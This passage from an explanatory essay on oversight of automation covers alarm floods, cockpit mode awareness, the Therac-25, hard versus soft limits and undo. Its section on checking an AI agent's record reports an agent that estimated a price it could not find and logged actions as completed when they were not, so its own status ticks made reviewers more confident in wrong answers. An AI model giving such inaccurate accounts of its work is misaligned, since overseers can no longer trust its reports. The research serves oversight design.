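| Most alarms in any ten minutes | Up to 10 (IEC and ISA) | Up to 20 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |
| Share of time in a flood | Under 1% | Up to 2.5% | More than 2.5% |
| Priority of the alarms that sound | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | No figure | No figure |

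The target of one alarm every ten minutes is based on an estimate that an operator needs ten minutes to assess the situation, act, and see the plant respond. Ten alarms in ten minutes would therefore take 100 minutes to handle. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering says operators may manage that rate for a short time if the alarms are simple. It also says that thousands of alarms a day are common in chemical plants, compared with 144 at the target rate.

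These limits are benchmarks for large plants with central control rooms, not measurements of how much a person can attend to, and the IChemE Safety Centre tells smaller plants to adjust them. The two ceilings for the worst ten minutes differ by a factor of two, so neither should be taken as the point where operators start to fail. The figures attributed to EEMUA come from the third edition of its guide, and EEMUA (2024) has since published a fourth.

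Just before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994, the alarm rate was far above both ceilings. According to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, staff faced a barrage of alarms for the five hours before the explosion. In the last 11 minutes, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. That averages 125 per operator in ten minutes, more than six times the higher ceiling.

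The refinery also had a fault much like the one at Three Mile Island. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists a control valve that was shut when the control system showed it was open, and displays that gave no overview of the process. The alarms were only part of the problem, because staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

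Ranking the alarms by priority could have helped a good deal. If 5 percent of the 275 alarms had been high priority, as the guidance suggests, each operator would have had about seven urgent alarms in those 11 minutes. The real number would probably have been higher, because the recommended shares describe alarms over a long period and an emergency produces a larger share of serious alarms, but the operators would still have known where to look first.

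HSE's principles go beyond ranking alarms and require each one to have a defined response and to sound early enough for the operator to carry it out. A designer who applied these requirements would remove many alarms, since a message that calls for no action can go in a log.

Ranking signals requires somebody to decide in advance which ones matter. At Three Mile Island, a designer might well have ranked the pipe temperature low, since it normally ran high and had a harmless explanation. Ranking works best for problems that designers have foreseen. For other problems, operators still need a way to find the readings that the designer thought unimportant.

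### Changes that the automation makes by itself

An alarm normally means that something has gone wrong, but automation can also change its own mode during normal operation. A pilot who misses the change may later make a mode error. Ranking alerts by urgency doesn't help much here, because the change may be harmless until the pilot acts as if the previous mode were still active.

Sarter and Woods (2000), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, define mode awareness as knowing and understanding the automation's current and future status and behaviour. They studied it in simulations of complete flights on the Airbus A320. Mode errors and automation surprises still occurred on this advanced aircraft, and there seemed to be more opportunities for pilots to intervene late or not at all. They treat the loss of mode awareness as a breakdown in coordination between people and machine,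 not just a failing of the pilot.

In their 1998 review, Woods and Sarter paraphrase a typical comment from pilots: "Unless you stare at it, changes can creep in." They also report that pilots lose track of the automation only occasionally in ordinary flying, and that this seldom has serious consequences because their expertise makes up for it. Simulator results are therefore better evidence of how pilots lose track of the automation than of how often this leads to harm.

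Sklar and Sarter (1999), in *Good vibrations*, attribute part of the problem to displays that depend on focal vision, meaning that pilots have to look straight at them. Pilots have little reason to look straight at a mode label they don't expect to change. Sklar and Sarter therefore tested touch as another way to signal unexpected mode changes. In a simulator, they gave flight instructors visual cues, vibrations from small devices worn on the arm, or both.

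Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* reports that the two groups with vibrations noticed nearly all of the changes and did better than the group with visual cues alone. For one change, pilots with vibrations responded in about two seconds, compared with about five for those without. For most others, the difference was about one second.

Noticing a change at all probably matters more than noticing it a few seconds sooner. The A320 near Strasbourg was losing 165 feet every three seconds, but its crew missed the descent altogether.

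However, a vibration that signals a mode change might not have helped that crew. If the captain forgot to change the mode, there was no change to signal, and the crew may have needed a reminder that an expected change had not happened.

Touch has practical limits too. Pilots sometimes missed the vibration when the arm wearing the device was busy, such as with the aircraft's controls, and other vibrations in a cockpit could mask it. Sklar and Sarter did find that the vibrations were just as effective while pilots performed visual tasks, which is the main reason for using a different sense. But a simple buzz gives little information about what has changed. In another simulator experiment, the control stick vibrated to warn pilots near the aircraft's limits, but this brought no improvement the first time they met an emergency. Touch therefore seems suited to getting a pilot to look at a display,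 which still has to explain the situation.

### Checking an AI agent's record

Operators of AI agents often have to catch up on work they didn't watch. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three Microsoft Research studies of how people check the record of an agent's work. The agent, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks in a web browser. Its record lists the plan, each action and the reason for it, with summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had used agents before.

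In the first study, participants used the existing interface to run three tasks at once. The person and the agent together got 1 of 9 completed pizza orders wrong, 5 of 10 recipe searches, and 10 of 12 calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them worked out the correct answer.

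The log was detailed, but participants found it long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final result. Reading it more carefully would not always have helped. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, although the cart in the browser held only two. Like the lamp at Three Mile Island, the log showed the attempted action rather than its result.

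The second study compared three shorter ways to present an agent's finished work. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A written summary linked to screenshots as evidence. A specification listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed, such as that the family would bring no guests to the museum. Participants judged whether the agent's answers were correct, and could also say they had too little information to tell.

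In 23 judgements of wrong answers per presentation, participants identified the answer as wrong 9 times (39 percent) with the flowchart, 12 times (52 percent) with the written summary and 15 times (65 percent) with the specification. Each presentation came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Judging a wrong answer took longest with the specification, at about nine minutes, compared with seven for the flowchart and five for the summary.

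Participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did badly. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent can visit the right website and follow a sensible plan but copy the wrong price, and a chart of its steps makes the plan easier to see than the wrong price. When the process wasn't shown, though, some participants couldn't see how the evidence fitted together.

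In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full record. Clicking a requirement took the participant to the relevant text and screenshot, and a tick, question mark or cross showed whether the agent had met it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this screen and four with a version of the original record. Half the answers were wrong.

The researchers reported their results as effect sizes, each calculated as the difference between two averages divided by how much individual results typically vary, with a small correction for sample size. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A minus sign means the redesigned screen had the lower figure, which for time means faster performance.

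| Measure | Original record | Redesigned screen | Effect size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | -0.65 | -1.54 to 0.12 |
| Time per answer, all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | -0.29 | -1.95 to 1.26 |
| Answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) | 0.18 | -0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence after missing a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

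Participants caught wrong answers an average of 41 seconds faster on the redesigned screen than on the original, and individual times typically varied by about a minute. If the times follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen catch on the redesigned screen would be faster than one on the original about 68 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference. Across all answers, not just the wrong ones they caught, participants saved about 12 seconds.

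The accuracy figure of 0.18 amounts to two more correct judgements out of 48. Working back from the published averages shows that participants rejected two right answers with the original record and none with the redesigned screen, and that they identified the same number of wrong answers with each, 13 of 24.

Confidence changed more. When participants missed a wrong answer, they were on average 1.2 points more confident with the redesigned screen. In the same terms as the time figure, a randomly chosen miss on the redesigned screen would come with higher confidence than one on the old screen about 73 times in 100. This is worrying because someone confident in a wrong answer has little reason to check it again.

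Chance can strongly affect the results of studies this small. Three of the four intervals in the table include zero, so the redesign may not have saved any time, and the interval for confidence only just excludes zero. The studies also can't rule out a useful gain in accuracy. Participants could use the browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the screens. Several said they wouldn't do that in everyday life.

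Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the ticks may explain some of the extra confidence. The researchers placed the ticks by hand but followed the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the screen showed a green tick. A participant could therefore see a row of ticks beside a wrong answer, with links to evidence that the agent had selected. One participant said they could check particular facts but not whether the search had been complete.

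### Does more transparency improve oversight?

Seeing more of what a machine does can help operators oversee it, but not always. Norman's argument for continual feedback explains why operators need information, but not how much they need. The crew at Three Mile Island needed one more fact and far fewer alarms. Half of the participants who needed to notice the estimate when checking the aquarium prices missed it, even though they could see the agent's steps.

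More information sometimes helps. In the approval-screen study by Hossain and colleagues, adding the user's original instruction and a log of events reduced unsafe approvals. A likely reason for the difference is that the instruction gave people something to compare with the agent's request, whereas the ticks repeated the agent's own judgement. Neither study tested this explanation. If it is right, designers should prioritise information that comes from outside the agent, such as the contents of the cart or the customer's contract date.

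How much feedback an operator can use also depends on when it arrives. Woods and Sarter describe an escalation principle, in which the need to monitor, communicate and process information grows as trouble gets worse or events speed up. An interface that is hard to use therefore adds work when the operator has the least time for it. A designer who tests a display only on a quiet day will overestimate how much of it people can use when something goes wrong. Operators can use much more feedback after the event, which is a good reason to keep a full record, but reading it then can't stop a payment that the agent has already made.

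An agent's interface could use different channels at different times. For example, a sound could mark when an agent switches from reading customer records to deleting them, and the screen could then show the rule the agent used to select those records. The sound would have to be rare, because operators would get used to a frequent one and stop noticing it.

Organisation is harder to judge, because it can improve speed and confidence without improving accuracy. The specification seems a better starting point than a list of steps, since it directs attention to what the answer must satisfy. The interface should mark a requirement as met only after an independent check, and otherwise show it as the agent's claim. It should also show what the agent looked for and failed to find. That would have given the aquarium participants a better chance of noticing that the price was an estimate.

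An experiment could separate these influences by varying them independently on the same tasks. Each participant would see either the full record or a short one, during the work or afterwards, organised by step or by requirement, and with or without a sound at important changes. Half the screens would take their status marks from the agent's account and half from a separate check of the result. The researchers would plant realistic errors, mostly rare ones, and measure how many errors participants caught, how many correct results they rejected, how long they took and whether their confidence matched their accuracy.

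A study comparing feedback designs would have to be much larger than the Microsoft studies. If a better design raised the share of errors caught from 54 percent, the rate in the third study, to 70 percent, researchers would need about 140 judgements of wrong results for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gain at the usual level of significance, compared with 24 in the third study. They could use the same judgements to compare the amount, timing, channel and organisation of feedback. Testing whether one influence depends on another, such as whether a long record helps only after the event, would take about four times as many judgements for a difference of the same size.

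If independent status marks raised detection and the agent's own marks raised only confidence, designers should work on sensing the real state before they refine the layout. If the source of the marks made no difference but a shorter record did, deciding what to leave out would be more urgent.

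## When something goes wrong, should the machine block, warn or obey?

Feedback leaves the response to the operator, but a machine can sometimes detect that a command looks wrong. Its designers then have to choose whether it should refuse the command, warn the operator or carry it out. A hard limit is one the operator can't override, while a soft limit produces a warning, after which the operator can go ahead.

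Deciding whether the machine should block, warn or obey is one part of error handling, which has four steps. Suppose a nurse means to set a drug pump to 5 millilitres an hour but types 50.

- Prevent: the pump takes the rate from the doctor's order, so the nurse has nothing to type.
- Detect: the pump compares 50 with the range the hospital allows for that drug.
- Explain: the screen shows that the rate is too high and that the pump has not started.
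- Recover: the nurse corrects the one wrong number, and the pump keeps everything else.

A usable error message states what happened, what state the system is in now, and what to do next. Shneiderman and colleagues ask for simple, specific instructions on what to do next. If someone enters an invalid postcode, for example, the form should take them back to the postcode and not make them retype the whole address. Designers can easily forget to include the system's state. The message "Invalid rate" leaves the nurse unsure whether the pump has stopped, is running at the old rate or is delivering 50 millilitres an hour.

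### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six people. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and government records.

The machine could treat a patient with electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a metal target, using about 100 times the current of an electron treatment because a filter then absorbed much of the output. A turntable moved the equipment for each treatment into the beam's path. The great danger was that the beam would fire at X-ray strength with the turntable in the wrong position.

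On 21 March 1986, a man came to a clinic in Tyler, Texas, for electron treatment of his back.

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays out of habit. She noticed, moved the cursor up, changed it to "e" and pressed the return key several times to keep the other values.
2. The screen showed "verified" and "beam ready", and she turned on the beam.
3. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and "treatment pause". The dose reading was 6 units of the 202 she had requested.
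4. She pressed "P" for "proceed", as she normally did after a pause. The machine stopped again with the same message.
5. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the second dose hit him. The operator couldn't see or hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken.

Later simulations estimated that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the 180 his doctors had prescribed. He died five months after the overdose. AECL's engineers couldn't reproduce the malfunction, so the clinic went back to using the machine. On 11 April the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died three weeks later.

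"Malfunction 54" met none of the requirements for an error message. A sheet on the machine described it as a "dose input 2" error, and the manual didn't explain the codes. An AECL technician later testified that it meant the dose had been too high or too low. A useful message could have read, "Beam stopped. Dose may be too high. Do not continue. Check the patient and call the physicist." The software could have displayed this without a measurement of the true dose, because an uncertain dose was reason enough to stop.

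The operator's response was reasonable given what she had learned from the machine. It often stopped for harmless reasons, and a therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The operator testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions (habituation) and that her training had led her to believe an overdose was virtually impossible. The false reading of 6 units also made it seem that the patient still needed nearly all of his treatment.

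After the second Tyler accident, AECL sent the clinics a letter that was not much more informative than the machine's error messages. AECL told them to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape over the switch, but did not describe the defect or the hazard. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made the company send a new notice.

### Separating the interface from the software

The first dose in Tyler came from a software fault, so a better message would not have prevented it. When the operator reached the bottom of the screen, the program treated the prescription as complete and spent about eight seconds setting the magnets that bend the beam. It detected corrections only early in that period. She finished her correction within the eight seconds, so one part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position while another kept the beam settings for X-rays. The software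 did not compare the two. The fault depended on fast typing, and the hospital's physicist had to practise before he could reproduce it reliably.

A different fault caused the last accident, in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. During setup, the program repeatedly added one to a counter, and it checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. The counter was a single byte, which can hold values from 0 to 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator gave the "set" command when the counter was at zero, so the program skipped the check, and the beam came on at full power with the turntable in a position meant only for lining up the patient. AECL corrected this by having the program set the counter to a fixed nonzero value instead of adding one to it.

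The older Therac-20 had the same data-entry fault as the Therac-25, but separate protective circuits kept its beam from turning on. At the University of Chicago, the fault blew fuses whenever a new class of students started using the machine, and nobody was hurt. AECL had left such hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on software.

| Part of the system | Fault | Result | Final repair |
|---|---|---|---|
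| Interface | Unexplained codes, and one key to continue after a dose error | Operators repeated the treatment | Clear messages, and full re-entry of the prescription after any dose error |
| Software | Missed corrections, and a counter that returned to zero | The beam came on in a dangerous state | Corrected code |
| Dose sensor | Gave a low reading when the beam was too strong | The screen showed an underdose | A separate circuit that stops the beam after one excessive pulse |
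| Hardware | No independent check of the turntable | A single software fault could injure a patient | An independent position sensor and interlocks |

The interface made some of the accidents worse, though Leveson and Turner call it "a side issue" and are right about what caused the first dose. The second Tyler patient died without the operator pressing "P" at all. In Hamilton, Ontario, however, an operator pressed "P" four times in July 1985 because the display showed "no dose" after each attempt. That November, Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to make dose-rate malfunctions end the treatment. AECL instead reduced the number of retries from five to three, so the Tyler operator could still press "P" four months later.

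A convenience can also weaken a check. The Therac-25 compared the settings made by hand in the treatment room with those the operator typed at the console. When operators complained that typing took too long, AECL let them copy the treatment-room values with the return key. A comparison catches far fewer errors when one set of numbers is copied from the other.

The strongest lesson is that a hard limit should not depend on the software it guards against. Designers have been slow to accept this. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years after the accidents, Leveson observes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

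### Hard and soft limits in aircraft

Hard limits are more controversial in aviation than they would be on the Therac-25. A pilot can have a good reason to exceed an aircraft's normal limits, but a Therac-25 operator had no good reason to want 100 times the normal beam current.

Engineers call the safe range of speeds, angles and loads the flight envelope. The Airbus A320 was the first airliner with software that fully protected this envelope. In normal operation, pilots of such aircraft can move the controls as far as they like, but the computers keep the aircraft inside the envelope. Airbus (2023) argues that this gives pilots the best performance while reducing the risk that they lose control or damage the aircraft. The argument is most persuasive in an emergency close to the ground. A pilot can pull the stick all the way back at once and get nearly all the lift the wing can produce, without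 feeling for the point where it stalls.

Boeing chose soft limits for the 777 and later models. Airways describes the approach as "command, don't constrain". The controls resist and the cockpit gives warnings as the aircraft approaches its limits, but the pilot can push past them. The best argument for this is that a pilot may face something worse than exceeding a limit. Aviation Today (1999) quotes Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot at the Air Line Pilots Association, who accepted that more than 3.8 G might damage an aircraft but added that "aircraft structural integrity is more severely compromised by terrain impact". (At 3.8 G, the wings carry 3.8 times the aircraft's weight.)

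The limit Rogers objected to is 2.5 G. Holding the aircraft up takes 1 G, which leaves 1.5 G to curve its path away from the ground, compared with 2.8 G if the pilot can pull 3.8 G. Starting from level flight, an aircraft that reached these loads immediately would climb about 66 metres in three seconds at 2.5 G and 124 metres at 3.8 G. The extra 58 metres could easily determine whether it clears a ridge.

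But the wing can produce that much lift only at high speed. Maximum lift grows with the square of the speed, so an aircraft flying at 1.3 times its stalling speed, as is typical on a landing approach, can pull only about 1.7 G before it stalls. The 2.5 G limit makes no difference below about 1.6 times the stalling speed. Rogers's argument therefore applies when an aircraft is flying fast, and Airbus's is stronger at lower speeds.

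A Qantas flight in October 2008 is a good argument against hard limits. One of three units on the Airbus A330 sent false readings of the wing's angle to the oncoming air, and the flight computers twice pitched the nose down to prevent a stall that wasn't happening. More than 100 people were injured. Pilots who favour soft limits cite the China Airlines 747 that fell 31,500 feet in 1985, because its crew pulled well over 2.5 G to recover, which a hard limit might have made impossible. This is a weaker argument, because full envelope protection might also have kept the 747 from rolling over.

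The danger of a soft limit is that the operator may override it when the machine is right. In February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop built by Bombardier flew too slowly on its approach to Buffalo, New York. The control column shook to warn of a stall, and the captain pulled it back when he should have pushed it forward. A safety device then pushed the column forward, but he could overpower it, as pilots can on a Boeing, and he pulled against it. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 50 people.

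These cases don't show which approach saves more lives, and the industry has not settled on one. A safety recommendation reproduced in SKYbrary's *SE040* asks that new aircraft protect against stalls and steep banks "using hard or soft limits".

### How often clinicians override drug alerts

Hospitals provide much more data than aviation, because their pumps and prescribing systems produce alerts all day. Smart infusion pumps check each setting against a library of limits for each drug. In *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions from 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. They found that clinicians overrode an average of 92.9 percent of soft-limit alerts. All the researchers work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps.

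The study also counts 425,898 "good catches", in which a setting changed after an alert. Hard limits account for 68 percent of them, partly because the study counts every hard-limit alert as a good catch. The data don't show how many of the original settings would have harmed anyone.

A nurse who meets a hard limit on a pump can also get around it by programming the pump by hand, without the drug library or any of its limits. A limit that is too strict may therefore lead nurses to work with no limits at all. About 4 percent of the infusions ran outside the library, though not necessarily because of a hard limit. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* describes a hospital in which some departments bypassed the library 34 percent of the time. Staff there found some limits too restrictive, and the hospital changed the library.

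Override rates are similarly high when doctors prescribe drugs. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, put the rate for drug interaction alerts at 79.8 percent. An earlier meta-analysis, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), put it at 90 percent.

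Overriding an alert is a problem only if the alert was right. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, many of which had pharmacists or doctors judge whether the overrides were appropriate.

| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46% to 95% | 63.4% to 100% |
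| Drug interaction | 56.3% to 95.6% | 0% to 95% |
| Dose | 82% to 96.8% | 43.9% to 88.8% |

The range for drug interactions is so wide that an average would mean little. In the studies that reported agreement between judges, the judges mostly agreed, so the differences between studies probably come from the alerts each hospital used and the criteria each study applied. O'Sullivan and colleagues found a similar spread, with rates of inappropriate overrides from 3.2 percent to over 90 percent.

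Even alerts that a system classes as very severe can be mostly unhelpful. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 of them at a large teaching hospital, where doctors overrode 88.2 percent. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2 percent of cases. Almost half of the alerts concerned a single combination of blood-thinning drugs. Blocking every prescription that triggered one of these alerts would have stopped many that the pharmacists had no objection to.

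False alarms can also make clinicians less responsive to correct alerts. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, overriding can become a habit, so that clinicians overlook alerts that could have prevented harm. But habit doesn't explain every inappropriate override. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, argue that fatigue is a more likely cause when override rates are similarly high for every type of alert. In a study they discuss, the rates varied by type, and inappropriate overrides were most common for drug-interaction alerts, perhaps because clinicians underestimated their relevance. If so, stating severity more clearly might help more than showing fewer alerts.

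### A trial of a nearly hard stop

A randomised trial at two hospitals in Philadelphia tested a prescribing system that blocked an order instead of warning about it. The order combined warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with an antibiotic that can strengthen its effect and cause bleeding. Nearly 2,000 clinicians received either a "nearly hard stop" or the usual intervention by a pharmacist. According to Penn Medicine, clinicians gave up the order after 57.2 percent of alerts in the "nearly hard stop" group and 13.5 percent in the pharmacist group.

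The hospitals' review board nevertheless ended the trial after six months, because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs immediately. There were 194 alerts in the first group, so the block stopped about 85 more orders than usual practice would have, or 21 for each known harmful delay. If a delay and a serious bleed are equally bad, the block was worthwhile only if more than one in 21 of those extra orders would have led to a serious bleed. The trial measured what clinicians ordered, so its results can't be used to tell whether the risk was that high.

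Brian Strom, who led the trial, told HCPLive that hospitals should use such blocks "extremely judiciously", where no alternative exists. He gave the example of prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman. This is a good candidate for a block because the harm is severe and waiting for a different acne treatment is unlikely to hurt the patient.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

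In the 737 MAX accidents, software called MCAS acted against the pilots, which goes further than blocking or warning them. It pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail when its single sensor indicated that the wing was close to stalling. Boeing added MCAS because the aircraft's larger engines tended to raise the nose in some conditions.

On 29 October 2018, the sensor that MCAS was using on Lion Air flight 610 gave a reading about 21 degrees too high. The aircraft was not close to a stall, but MCAS pushed the nose down. The captain raised it again with a switch on the control column, which interrupted MCAS, but MCAS could act again five seconds after he released the switch. He countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who countered it less effectively. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

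In principle, the pilots had the final authority, because two cockpit switches cut off power to the tail's motor. A different crew had used them the day before, when the same aircraft had the same fault, and had landed safely. But the Lion Air crew had little practical authority over MCAS, because Boeing had not told pilots that it existed. They had to recognise its effects among several other warnings caused by the bad sensor. Pulling back on the column, which stopped automatic nose-down movement of the tail on earlier 737s, did not stop MCAS.

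Knowing about the system was not enough to prevent the second accident either, on 10 March 2019. Boeing had told airlines about MCAS by then, and the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used the cut-off switches, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't manually turn the wheel that moves the tail. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

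In an earlier conflict between pilots and automation, the crew of an Airbus A300 pushed the nose down while the autopilot moved the tail to raise it. The aircraft crashed at Nagoya, Japan, in 1994, killing 264 people. The FAA's *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996) was a response to the crash.

A machine should not always give way to an operator who keeps countering it. In the Colgan crash, as on the Lion Air flight, the machine pushed forward and the pilot pulled back, but the Colgan machine was right to do so. Independent evidence distinguished the two flights. Lion Air's other sensor showed that the wing was not close to stalling, whereas the Colgan aircraft really was flying too slowly. Boeing's revised software compares both sensors and does not act if they disagree. It also acts only once for each event, and never so strongly that the pilots can't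 counter it with the column.

### When each response is right

The choice depends on how severe the harm would be, how often the machine is wrong and how much time there is. For example, suppose a pump flags 1,000 settings, 50 of them dangerous. With a soft limit, nurses override the warning for all 950 safe settings and for 40 of the dangerous ones. A hard limit would stop those 40 but would also delay 950 legitimate treatments, so the hard limit is worth having only if a dangerous dose is at least 24 times as bad as a delay.

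Now suppose that 900 of the 1,000 flagged settings are dangerous and that nurses override the warning for 720 of them. A hard limit stops all 720 and delays 100 legitimate treatments, so the limit is worthwhile even if a delay is seven times as bad as a dangerous dose. Improving the machine's accuracy therefore does more to justify a hard limit than showing that clinicians ignore its warnings.

A wrong block does more harm when the blocked action is urgent. A patient can wait a day for an acne drug but not for an urgent antibiotic. Time also affects whether a warning is useful, since an operator with two seconds to respond can't weigh the evidence.

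| Response | When it is suitable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | The harm is small or the operator can undo it | Hiding records from a list |
| Warn | The machine is often wrong, and the operator has time and relevant knowledge | An interaction between drugs the patient has already taken together safely |
| Block | The harm is severe, the machine is rarely wrong, and waiting is safe | X-ray beam current with no target in place |
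| Act alone | The harm is severe and the operator has no time, and independent sensors agree | An airbag |

Designers can also make a block narrower. In the example of the 400 customer records, the system could hold back the 37 that show recent payments and let the operator delete the other 363. This avoids most of the harm of a wrong block. Similarly, a hospital could let a pharmacist release a blocked order, as long as a pharmacist is always available.

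### What data would settle the choice

Override rates alone aren't enough to decide whether a limit should be hard or soft. Researchers need to know whether each alert was right, what the operator did, and what happened afterwards, including any harm from delay. Few have collected all of this. Ray and colleagues found that only 3 of 22 systematic reviews reported how often overrides were inappropriate, and O'Sullivan and colleagues found clinical outcomes in only 5 of 44 studies. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review for the US health agency AHRQ, concludes that alerts reduce medication errors, but that studies generally measure benefits and harms separately, which makes the net benefit hard to estimate.

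Hospitals could test pump limits before using them. In *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, researchers programmed pumps for newborns with rates 2, 5 and 10 times too high, based on errors staff had reported, to see which the proposed limits would catch. This tests detection but not how nurses respond.

A randomised trial could measure the rest by making the same limit hard in some wards and soft in others, then counting injuries from both overdoses and delays. If 1 percent of soft-limit alerts led to an injury and a hard limit halved that, researchers would need about 4,700 alerts in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A typical hospital in the study by Souza and colleagues would produce that many in about 14 months, so a dozen hospitals could do it in five or six weeks. Differences between wards would raise the number of alerts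 needed somewhat, and reviewers would have to examine patients' records to identify the injuries.

Nobody can run such a trial with passengers, but airlines could use flight recordings to count how often each protection activated, how often its sensors were wrong and how often the crew had a good reason to exceed the limit. Researchers could test the rare cases in simulators, provided that they include both false alarms and real dangers and don't tell the pilots which to expect. Testing only pilot errors would favour hard limits, while testing only sensor failures would favour soft ones.

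## Which actions can be reversed, and what does reversal take?

It is acceptable for a system to carry out a doubtful command if the operator can undo the result. Raskin's proposal to replace confirmations with undo depends on this. Thimbleby (1991) points out that operators must be able to undo a mistake, not just notice it. Whether they can depends on what the software saved before the action and on what has happened since.

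### How software undoes an action

Prakash and Knister, in *A Framework for Undoing Actions in Collaborative Systems*, explain that almost all undo systems keep a history list, which records each operation in the order it happened. To undo an operation, the software carries out its inverse, such as deleting a character that was inserted. The list also has to hold enough data to work out each inverse. If someone deletes the character at position 10, the software must record which character it was so that it can restore it.

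The other method is to save a snapshot, a copy of the whole earlier state, and restore it. A snapshot takes more storage but works even if the software has corrupted the data in a way nobody understands, whereas an inverse operation relies on the original operation having worked as intended.

Systems also differ in how far back they go. Single-step undo reverses only the latest operation. Multi-step undo moves back through the list of past operations, and a redo command moves forward again. The text editor Emacs uses history undo, which adds each undo to the end of the list as if it were a new operation, so the user can undo an undo and get back to any earlier state.

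Without this feature, users of multi-step undo can lose work by accident. Dix, Mancini and Levialdi (1996), in *Alas I am Undone*, describe a Microsoft Word 6 user who undoes too many steps and brushes the space bar while reaching for the redo button. Word treated the space as a new command and discarded the redo list, so the user could lose up to 100 steps of work.

### Undoing one step out of order

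People often notice a mistake only after they or others have done more work. They then want to undo one earlier operation and keep the rest, which is much harder than undoing operations in order from the most recent. Prakash and Knister give the example of a circle with a radius of 6, which one operation doubles to 12 and a second sets to 4. If the software undoes the first operation by applying its inverse, it halves the current radius to 2, a size the circle never had. If the user then undoes the second operation, the radius returns to 12 instead of the original 6.

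Later edits can also shift the position that an undo relies on. Suppose one person inserts "x" at position 4 of "abcd", giving "abcxd", and a colleague then inserts "y" at the start, giving "yabcxd". Undoing the first insertion means deleting the character at position 4, but that character is now "c".

Prakash and Knister developed a method that tracks such shifts, so it would delete the character at position 5. When a later operation depends on the one the user wants to undo, the method detects the conflict and blocks the undo until somebody undoes the later operation. This is safer than guessing, but it means an action that is easy to undo at first can soon become difficult to undo.

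When an AI agent takes fifty actions, many of the later ones can depend on earlier ones. If it merges two customers' accounts at step 12 and calculates a combined bill at step 30, undoing step 12 alone leaves a bill for an account that no longer exists.

### A function and an intention

Abowd and Dix (1992), in *Giving undo attention*, studied undo in editors that several people use at once, and came to see it as "a user intention to be supported by the system". The system's undo function makes a defined change to a list of commands. The user's intention is to get back to a situation they were happy with by any means available, such as dragging a file back after dropping it in the wrong folder. The function can run exactly as designed without fulfilling that intention, as it does when the circle ends up with a radius of 2.

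Undo also can't be as simple as most people assume. *Reflections on Undo*, by Mancini, Dix and Levialdi, proves that no system with more than two states can have an undo that always cancels the previous command completely, including when that command was itself an undo. If a user types either "a" or "b" on a blank page, undo brings back the blank page in both cases. A second undo should cancel the first, so it has to produce "a" in one case and "b" in the other. But if the first undo left everything as it was before, the system is in the same state in both cases and can't produce different results.

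Real systems make undo work by keeping a history that the screen doesn't show and by treating undo differently from other commands. As a result, the same undo button can have different effects on two identical screens. Mancini and colleagues cite experiments in which experienced Word users had great difficulty predicting what undo would do in some contexts. An interface can help by naming the action that undo would reverse, for example "Undo delete 400 records".

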